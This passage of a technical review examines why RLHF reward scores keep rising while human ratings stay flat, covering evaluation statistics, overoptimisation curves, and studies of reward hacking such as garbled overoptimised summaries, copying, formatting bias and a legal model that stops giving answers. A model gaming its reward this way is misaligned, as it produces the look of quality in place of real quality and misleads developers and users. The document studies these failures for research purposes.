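Ignoring such dependence makes results look stronger than they are. In the social-media data that Pandita and colleagues used, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. When the simulation treated the raters as new for each comment, 500 ratings were enough for a significant difference in accuracy. When it kept the batches together, 2,500 were needed. In *evalci*, a software package for comparing model evaluations, Chandrahas (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Evan Miller that correct standard errors can be more than three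 times the naive ones when a model answers the same questions repeatedly. A standard error three times as large means the effective sample is one ninth the size. To account for this, the package resamples whole groups of related results instead of single results.

Lee found almost no such inflation on Chatbot Arena when checking for dependence within prompts, but users there rarely send the same prompt twice. The finding doesn't apply to a project with a fixed set of 50 prompts or three employees as raters. Such a project does best to give each new prompt to a new person where it can, which reduces both problems.

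Choosing prompts well can help more than any of this. Suppose the policy wins 60% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest, for an average of 55%. If the developers know in advance which half improved, 196 comparisons on that half will detect the improvement as reliably as 785 on the mixture, although the result then applies only to that kind of prompt. Lee proves that no allocation of ratings gives a substantial advantage when the improvement is spread thinly over all kinds of prompt, as it mostly was in the Arena data.

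### Variation between training runs

These calculations apply only to two particular models. A developer testing whether a training method works faces another source of error, because the same method can produce a better or worse policy with a different random seed.

The summarisation results of Ziegler and colleagues show how large this may be. On Reddit posts, they compared a policy trained with 60,000 labels with one trained with 30,000. Three labellers compared the summaries of each of 1,024 posts, and the policy with more labels won the majority vote on only 40% of them. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the result is more than six standard errors below 50%. Chance in the sample of posts can't explain that, so the labellers really did prefer that particular 30,000-label policy. But doubling the labels should hardly make a method worse, and the same 60,000-label policy won 79% of the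 time against a policy trained with 15,000. Ziegler and colleagues thought the comparison was "likely contaminated by noise". The noise most likely came from the training runs, though labelling quality also varied during the project.

If the true win rate varies between runs with standard deviation $\tau$, then an evaluation of $R$ runs with $n$ comparisons in total has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

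If $\tau$ is 5 points, one run with 1,000 comparisons gives a standard error of 5.2 points for the method, almost all of it from variation between runs. Five runs with 200 comparisons each reduce it to 2.7 points without more ratings. This requires four more training runs, which is why so few projects do it. Error bars based only on the ratings leave out $\tau$ and are misleadingly short, which is why Ziegler and colleagues omitted theirs.

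A flat result from a single run is therefore quite weak evidence against a method, however many people rate the model's outputs. It can still be strong evidence about the model the run produced, which is all a developer needs when deciding whether to release that model.

### Showing that an improvement is absent

A small evaluation can show no significant difference even when the improvement is large. For example, 50 comparisons can miss a gain that several million users might notice. To show that ratings did not rise, a developer has to rule out any improvement large enough to matter.

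An equivalence test can show that ratings changed by less than a margin $m$, the largest difference the developer is willing to ignore. The developer tests whether the true win rate is below $50\% + m$ and whether it is above $50\% - m$, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies between the two limits. If the models are equal, the developer needs about $2.14/m^2$ comparisons for 80% power, which is 860 for a margin of 5 points and 5,400 for 2 points. Often only the upper limit matters, because the question is whether training helped. Testing only that limit takes about $1.55/m^2$ comparisons, or 620 for a margin of 5 points.

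The evaluation with 51% wins from 200 comparisons has a 90% interval of 45% to 57%, so it doesn't show an improvement, but it doesn't rule out a gain of 5 points either. Branwen's test has a 90% interval of 38.6% to 49.9%. That rules out a gain of 5 points, but it doesn't show that the models are equivalent, because the tuned one may have been much worse.

The developer should choose the margin before seeing the ratings, because a margin chosen afterwards can be set to fit wherever the interval ends. When the reward score has risen, a natural margin is the win rate it predicts. If the predicted win rate is 60% and the interval's upper limit is 57%, the evaluation has excluded the predicted improvement, though a smaller one remains possible.

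Lee suggests planning the sample from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In one example, a pilot of 50 comparisons with 56% wins leads to a required sample of 731 comparisons. This estimate is very imprecise because the pilot's interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. A true win rate of 70% would need only 66 comparisons, while one close to 50% would need many thousands. A pilot can identify a very large difference, but for smaller ones it is safer to calculate power for a range of plausible effects, as Card and colleagues recommend.

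### Exaggerated gains and the best checkpoint

Small evaluations also distort the improvements they find. With 100 comparisons, a result is significant only if the observed win rate reaches about 60%. If the true win rate is 55%, about one evaluation in six reaches that threshold, and the win rates in those evaluations average 62%. All of them show at least twice the real gain. If the true win rate is only 52%, about one significant result in eight wrongly favours the baseline. Card and colleagues drew language researchers' attention to these errors of size and sign. If a team gets a 54% win rate with a method that got 62% in someone else's small study, the difference may be due to the small study exaggerating the gain.

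Picking the best checkpoint has a similar effect inside a single project. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, all exactly as good as the reference model, and collects 200 comparisons for each. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will show a win rate of about 55% on average, and there is a 22% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than the reference model.

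One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each checkpoint. Chandrahas includes Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.005 instead of 0.05, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are equal.) When the procedure was applied to a published table of nine models' scores on a benchmark of 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. With ten checkpoints, the 0.005 threshold raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of 55% from 785 to about 1,330 per checkpoint.

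It is usually cheaper to use the first ratings only to choose a checkpoint, then collect new ratings for only that checkpoint. Alternatively, the developer can choose the checkpoint before collecting any ratings, either by reward score or, as Branwen did, by training step, so that the choice does not bias the ratings.

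## How can the reward score keep rising after quality has stopped?

Even if the evaluation was large enough and the ratings really are flat, the score can still have risen, because it reflects an output's quality plus the reward model's error, and training raises the sum. Good outputs become more common, but so do outputs that the reward model overrates. Early in training, better answers may be the easiest way to raise the score. Once the policy produces good answers most of the time, the remaining differences in score come largely from errors, and training can keep raising the score by favoring overrated outputs.

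Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated it most. In best-of-n sampling, the more outputs a developer draws, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because the reward model greatly overestimated it.

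Optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates, whatever the cause of the error, so overoptimisation alone doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or there were too few training labels.

### An example with three outputs

An appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* contains an example small enough to work through by hand. A model has three possible outputs for a prompt:

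| Output | Starting probability | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Quality is the probability that the output is acceptable. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature. Output C has far more of this feature than the other outputs. The reward model correctly scores A above B, and its only mistake is scoring C highest. This mistake is hard to notice because the starting model rarely writes C. Among pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting model, the reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time.

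Optimisation multiplies each probability by $e^{t r}$, where $r$ is the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta = 1/t$, so a larger $t$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

At $t = 10$ the multipliers are $e^{6.2}$, $e^{4.8}$ and $e^{6.4}$. Only their ratios matter, so we can divide all three by $e^{6.2}$. The weights are then 0.49 for A, $0.49 \times e^{-1.4} = 0.1208$ for B and $0.02 \times e^{0.2} = 0.0244$ for C. They sum to 0.6353, which gives probabilities of 0.7713, 0.1902 and 0.0385. Expected quality is

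$$0.7713 \times 0.9 + 0.1902 \times 0.6 + 0.0385 \times 0.4 = 0.824.$$

The same steps for other values of $t$ give:

| $t$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL divergence | Expected reward | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.61 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
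| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Until about $t = 29$, most of the probability that moves goes from B to A, which raises both the reward and the quality. By then B has almost no probability left, and the reward can rise further only if probability moves from A to C. Each unit that moves from A to C raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers the quality by 0.5.

At about $t = 121$, expected quality is back where it started, although the reward is higher than when quality peaked. A developer who tested only that policy would find it no better than the reference model and might conclude that training had never worked. A policy from $t = 30$ would have been clearly better. Branwen ran his blind test on a checkpoint from shortly before he expected a collapse, so an earlier checkpoint of his music model might also have done better.

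### Why a high correlation is not enough

Two identities explain the table. As optimisation gets stronger, the average reward and the average quality $q$ change at the rates

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_t[r]}{dt} = \operatorname{Var}_t(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_t[q]}{dt} = \operatorname{Cov}_t(q, r).$$

The subscript $t$ means that the averages are over the current policy's outputs. The average reward keeps rising because a variance is never negative. Quality rises only while the higher-scoring outputs of the *current* policy also tend to be better, and it can fall because a covariance can be negative.

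Developers usually check a reward model on outputs from the reference model. In the example, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 on those outputs, nearly all of it due to the contrast between A and B. By $t = 100$ the policy practically never writes B, so the same reward model scores almost only A and C, and the correlation between reward and quality is close to −1.

The starting correlation is a poor guide to the result of strong optimisation, as a small change to the example shows. Lowering C's reward from 0.64 to 0.60 raises the correlation only from 0.88 to 0.91, but A now has the highest reward, so quality climbs towards 0.9 and never falls. C makes up only 2% of the starting outputs, so its reward barely affects the correlation, but it determines where strong optimisation ends up.

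### Measuring the curve with a gold reward

To measure overoptimisation without the cost of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and its score served as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. The team kept 10% of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, by best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

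As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls how soon the curve bends down. Both are constants fitted to each curve, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

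The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the gold score peaked at 19 samples, where the divergence is 2, the gain would be gone by about 8,100 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak, so it declines more gradually.

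Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores on single prompts are much more erratic. In one example, a reward model with only 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a muddled sentence about a tornado, which raised the reward score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

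#### What bends the curve down?

Random error in the reward can't explain the decline on its own. Suppose the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Among outputs with a given score, average quality then rises in a straight line with the score, at a slope of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

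If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores two points above average is one point better on average. Half the apparent gain is real, however high the score goes.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within that data, the reward model learns to reward length. Further training against that reward model then produces answers much longer than any in the data, but the extra length no longer improves them.

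Their results with larger reward models fit this account. In the reinforcement learning runs, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size grew. A larger reward model thus delayed the decline more than it sped up the early gain. More training labels also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation.

The team compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise sooner, as both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

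#### Does the KL penalty prevent it?

In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A penalty could keep the policy near the peak gold score but couldn't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a KL penalty.

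Replacing the reward model during training should help more. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

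#### How far does the gold-reward result carry over?

The gold reward model was a convenient substitute for human labellers, but its labels contained none of their disagreement or carelessness. It also had the same architecture as the models trained on its labels, so they may have shared some of its mistakes and looked better than they were. The study also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what developers want. It is strong evidence that learning a judge's preferences imperfectly is enough to produce the rise and fall, but the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shouldn't be read as forecasts for another project.

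Overoptimisation evidently doesn't require a separate reward model. The same shape of curve has since appeared in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on comparisons without fitting such a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

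### The same turn with human raters

Two years before the gold-reward study, another OpenAI team had measured the curve using human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, weakening the KL penalty from one policy to the next. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

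People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but as optimisation grew stronger, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, until the reward model was "anti-correlated with human preferences". This is the same change of sign as in the three-output example, but measured with real raters.

The appendices to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* include summaries from an overoptimised policy. The summary of a post about a landlord who has left a fridge broken for a month begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a plea for help. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, passwords and debt use many of the same misspelt phrases. Each still conveys roughly what its post is about, so the policy had kept some of its summarising skill but adopted a style that the reward model scored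 far too highly.

That policy had been optimized to a KL divergence of 250, according to the graph's caption, while the team's two final policies stopped at 14 and 18. A developer with flat ratings can't assume that an ordinary run has passed the peak just because a peak exists. The KL divergence at the peak depends on the reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues traced the full reinforcement learning curve for only one reward model.

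Less extreme training also made summaries harder for the reward model to rank. The larger reward model agreed with a labeller on 69.7% of pairs from the larger supervised model, but on 62.3% of pairs from the larger final policy. Agreement between labellers fell as well, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so at that stage the reward model still predicted one labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did.

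Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples. When they selected samples by ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward model. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries similar in quality, even though PPO had moved further from the starting model. The rise in reward may therefore be a better guide to overoptimisation than the KL divergence for comparing the two methods.

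### Predicting the first part of the curve

The curves described so far come from measurements made after optimisation. PACE, a method from Choi and colleagues, forecasts only the start of the curve but needs no optimisation. Its forecast is $A\sqrt{d} + Bd$, where $d$ is again the KL divergence itself, not its square root, and $A$ and $B$ are derived from the starting outputs. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve has the same form when written with this $d$, $\alpha\sqrt{d} - \beta d$, but they fitted its constants to a long stretch of finished optimisation.

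Let $Z$ be an output's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\bar{J}$ be its human-rated quality minus the average. Then

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{J}Z], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[\bar{J}Z^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{J}Z]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3].$$

$A$ measures how strongly quality rises with the score overall. The first part of $B$ gives most weight to outputs with extreme scores, and it is negative if those outputs are worse than average. Two reward models with the same correlation can differ in this part, for instance if one gives its highest scores to mediocre outputs. The second part of $B$ adjusts for lopsided scores. If a few scores are far above the rest, the same degree of reweighting produces more KL divergence, so the gain at a given divergence is smaller.

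In most of the tests, one person's ratings played the part of the reward score, and the average of the other people's ratings served as quality. Keeping the two apart matters, because a rater's random errors would otherwise count as agreement between score and quality. Choi and colleagues calculated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the outputs, predicted the gain on the remaining 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The average errors at a KL divergence of 0.10 were:

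| Outputs and source of the score | Actual gain | Error using $A$ and $B$ | Error using $A$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Each dataset has its own rating scale, so the rows aren't comparable. In each row, the forecast with both terms was off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. The second term clearly improved the forecasts for summaries and translations but hardly improved those for stories. More flexible curve-fitting methods did about as well with the same ratings, so the accuracy comes more from having repeated ratings than from this particular formula. $B$ is also hard to estimate precisely. Depending on the dataset, a quarter to a half of the estimates had intervals that included zero.

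The forecast holds only for gentle optimisation. Even best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-n, usually has a divergence of about 0.19, which is outside the range that Choi and colleagues checked. They also stress that a negative $B$ doesn't predict an eventual decline.

The three-output example shows why. Its starting probabilities give $A = 0.194$ and $B = -0.008$. At a divergence of 0.10, the forecast gain is 0.061 and the actual gain 0.059. At a divergence of 2.3, the forecast gain is 0.276, which would put quality at 1.02 on a scale that ends at 1, but actual quality has fallen by 0.19. Output C is so rare at the start that it has almost no effect on $A$ or $B$. Developers can therefore use PACE to decide whether a reward is worth optimising at all, but not when to stop a normal training run.

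### Errors that do no harm

Every learned reward has errors, but many of them never cause a decline. Adding a constant to every score, for example, doesn't change the policy that optimisation produces. Best-of-n selects the same outputs under any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, such as squeezing the high ones together. Reinforcement learning would move probability at a different rate under that distortion, but it would still favour the same outputs.

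Other errors produce a plateau. Suppose output C in the example had a quality of 0.9, the same as A. Quality would then climb to 0.9 and stay there while the reward kept rising, because moving probability from A to C wouldn't change quality. This explains why later checkpoints stop improving. But the trained policy would still be better than the reference model, so a plateau can't explain a 50% win rate between them unless it begins almost as soon as training does.

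Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change under best-of-n and similar methods: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the last case, the reward scores worse outputs higher even among the reference model's typical ones, so it is best to use the reference model unchanged.

They also present a theorem that any bounded measure of quality can change direction at most once, but this is too general. Suppose outputs have quality 1 if their score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 otherwise. Expected quality under best-of-n is then 0.40 for one sample, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 50 and 0.99 for 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average quality, plotted against the score, changes direction at most once. This is a plausible assumption for averages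 over many prompts, but a single prompt like the riddle may well violate it. A developer who sees quality fall between two checkpoints has good reason to stop there, but the earlier checkpoint is not guaranteed to be the best available.

Where an error lies can matter more than how many outputs it affects. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made higher scores mean lower quality among the top-scoring 5%. The score was exactly right for the other 95%. But best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, so with 50 samples it has a 92% chance of picking one from the faulty 5%. From about 50 samples onwards, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gave about 10% higher quality than always taking the top one.

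Choosing how soft to make the rule required true quality scores for a sample of the answers, because the reward scores alone don't show where quality starts to fall. In a more realistic experiment, the team trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 labels from a gold reward model, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Selecting answers with some of these reward models improved quality up to a point and then reduced it. With others, even slight selection made the answers worse, because their scores conflicted with the gold reward from the start.

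## When is the reward wrong in a way that more labels would not fix?

Optimisation exploits a reward model's errors wherever they come from, but the cure depends on the source. Suppose a developer could collect unlimited labels of the same kind, from the same labellers, under the same instructions, on outputs from the same model. Call the resulting reward model $r_\infty$, the one in use $\hat r$, and the reward the developer really wants $r^*$. Then

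$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_\infty) + (r_\infty - r^*).$$

More labels shrink only the first bracket. The reward is wrong in the strict sense if the second bracket is large enough to steer the policy towards worse outputs.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. This test is useful but slightly too narrow. Doubling every score preserves that order, but it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so the policy drifts further (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

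### A flipped sign

Labels can't correct a fault in the code that uses them. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still had a reason to write natural English. In effect it was maximising

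$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which favours fluent text that the labellers would like least. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished.

More labels would have made this worse, because a more accurate reward model would have identified the most objectionable text more reliably. Anyone who read the outputs would have noticed the problem at once. The full-stop rule that Branwen inherited from the same code was harder to spot, because his model merely failed to learn.

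### Criteria missing from the instructions

Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to choose useful, accurate summaries and to penalise information that was not in the source, but did not tell them to penalise copying. The policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But labellers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human summary, by similar margins.

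The team suggests that copying may have been the easiest way to be accurate, or that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. Either way, another 60,000 labels under the same instructions would still have rewarded copying. The win rates did not show that copying was unwanted, because the final evaluation used the same labelling company and instructions.

### Length and formatting

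Labellers can also reward a feature that usually accompanies quality. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, ACL 2025) examines length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. In about 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones.

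Those differences don't prove bias, since better answers may also be longer and better organised. So the team removed a feature from answers that contained it and left the rest unchanged. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature and recorded how often a judge preferred the original, which would be 50% of the time if the judge had no preference.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
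|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX after training to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

A list can make an answer easier to read, so some departure from 50% is reasonable, but bold text is unlikely to improve 19 answers in 20. The biases also vary a lot between models. The retraining that produced OffsetBias weakened the preference for bold text but strengthened the preference for lists.

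Zhang and colleagues then tested how little data could create such a bias. They deleted every example with the feature from a set of comparisons and added a few pairs in which the formatted answer was always labeled better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

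The percentage makes the effect look more surprising than it is. After the deletions, only the added pairs had any information about bold text or lists, and they all showed the same preference. Ordinary data would contain counterexamples, so creating the same bias would probably take more added pairs.

The bias carried over to the policy. The team trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 against the biased reward models, using PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Bold text and lists became more common, especially under PPO and under repeated rounds of DPO on fresh outputs. The main runs used a reward model trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, about 2% together, but the team also ran repeated DPO with 0.35% bold pairs or 0.7% list pairs alone. In another experiment, DPO increased both formats even when the reward model was trained without added pairs, so deleting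 formatted examples did not remove the bias. The study counted formats in the policies' answers and did not ask people to rate them.

### Legal answers that never reach an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions using a reward that measured only surface features. The reward was a weighted sum of citation, legal jargon and word counts, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

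The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a readable yes or no dropped from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and generation stopped at 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so responses grew until the limit cut off the last line.

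Only about 35 responses still contained an answer, and 66% of these were correct, compared with 56% before training. That sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed. Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward, but their assumptions show only that the reward does not depend on whether a response contains an answer, because two responses with the same counts score the same. They report a single training run, and a rerun with a higher token limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering or was only reaching the limit before it answered.

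Sahoo and Shenk wrote this reward by hand rather than learning it from human comparisons. Labellers would presumably reject a legal answer with no conclusion, and a reward model would partly learn that preference. The experiment is good evidence that a policy will sacrifice whatever the reward omits, but a learned reward is more likely to give surface features too much weight than to omit correctness altogether.

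### One score for people who want different things

Labels can be honest and careful and still produce a wrong reward if the labellers disagree about what is good. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 points. On average, B is better by 0.8 points. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of choices that go to A is

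$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) = 0.531.$$

With unlimited labels, the reward model will therefore score A 0.12 points above B. A choice records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, so the scores barely reflect the minority's stronger feeling.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model that can't see who made each choice ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which they beat the alternatives. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) stresses that this holds even with infinitely many samples, and that the ranking need not match average satisfaction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that with more than two answers, the Borda count tends to favour a compromise that no group strongly dislikes.

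*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the answers about as widely when annotators had disagreed as when they had largely agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. In theory, a small lead such as 0.12 would reveal the disagreement, but these models give larger leads on divisive prompts, so the predicted win rate will be too high.

A different kind of label can recover some of the lost information. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify groups with different preferences, but rankings of three or more answers can. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead models how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preferences are strong.

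### A reward model that contradicts its own labels

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) scored 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, using an OpenAssistant reward model whose training data included those pairs. On 26% of them, the model gave the higher score to the response the human had rejected. An earlier version, not yet trained on this dataset, had disagreed with the human labels on 43%. Training corrected many of those errors, but it also made the model wrong on 8% of all pairs, which the earlier version had scored correctly.

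When a reward model's scores contradict its labellers' choices, the reward looks wrong, but biased labels alone would not cause this. A reward model that had learned the labellers' biases perfectly would match their choices. Contradictions arise when the labels are inconsistent or the network fits them badly.

Inconsistent labelling alone could account for much of the 26%. OpenAI's summarisation labellers, for example, agreed with one another on 70.8% of pairs from one model. At that level of agreement, even a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice must contradict at least about 18% of individual labels. The Anthropic data may not be equally noisy, but a contradiction rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often labellers disagree.

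Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 73% of pairs, the labels did not differ between the two responses. In the remaining pairs, the labels matched the human preference for 86% of those that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but for only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. The team concludes that confusing or noisy pairs partly explain these errors. That is plausible, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also be making the same mistakes.

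The clearest sign of a spurious feature comes from their rewriting test, in which another model changed the tone of a random 1% of pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in how positive the text sounded explained part of the drop. Such a small drop suggests that tone accounts for little of the original 26% disagreement. I would put most of that disagreement down to noise and poor fit.

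### When does a wrong reward show in the ratings?

A biased reward separates the score from the ratings only if the evaluation raters don't share the bias. Suppose training raises quality by $\Delta q$ and some irrelevant feature, such as bold text, by $\Delta f$. If the labellers give that feature $b_L$ points per unit and the raters give it $b_E$, then

$$\text{rise in score} = \Delta q + b_L\,\Delta f, \qquad \text{rise in raters' preference} = \Delta q + b_E\,\Delta f.$$

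If a policy's answers gain one unit of a feature that labellers value at half a point of reward, but their quality does not change, the reward model predicts a win rate of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, against the old version. Raters who share the labellers' taste will produce that win rate, and the project will look like a success, while raters indifferent to the feature will produce a win rate of 50%. Whether people who share the bias are being misled is a separate problem.

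A gap therefore arises only if the raters judge differently from the labellers or the reward model exaggerates what the labellers like. Raters and labellers can easily differ when the labels come from an AI judge. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favours emojis and links but people do not, so a policy trained on GPT-4's choices could fill its answers with both without improving its human ratings. Judgements can also differ when the mix of people changes between labelling and rating. If the raters were split equally between the two groups in the earlier example, A's win rate would fall from 53% to 44%.

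Branwen labelled and rated his tunes himself, so a peculiarity of his taste can't explain his flat result. But he heard only about ten seconds of each tune when labelling, compared with 20 in the blind test. If a tune became tedious after ten seconds, he could have preferred it when labelling but rejected it in the blind test. He doesn't test this, but if it happened, more ten-second labels would not have helped.

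### Controlling for length and format

A known bias can be removed directly from the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Training penalised the quality output for tracking the number of bold words or list items and encouraged the format output to track them instead. In their best versions, the preference for bold text fell from 89% to about 53–55%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

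Length bias is harder to remove. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard reward model. The best method tested reduced this only to 0.468.

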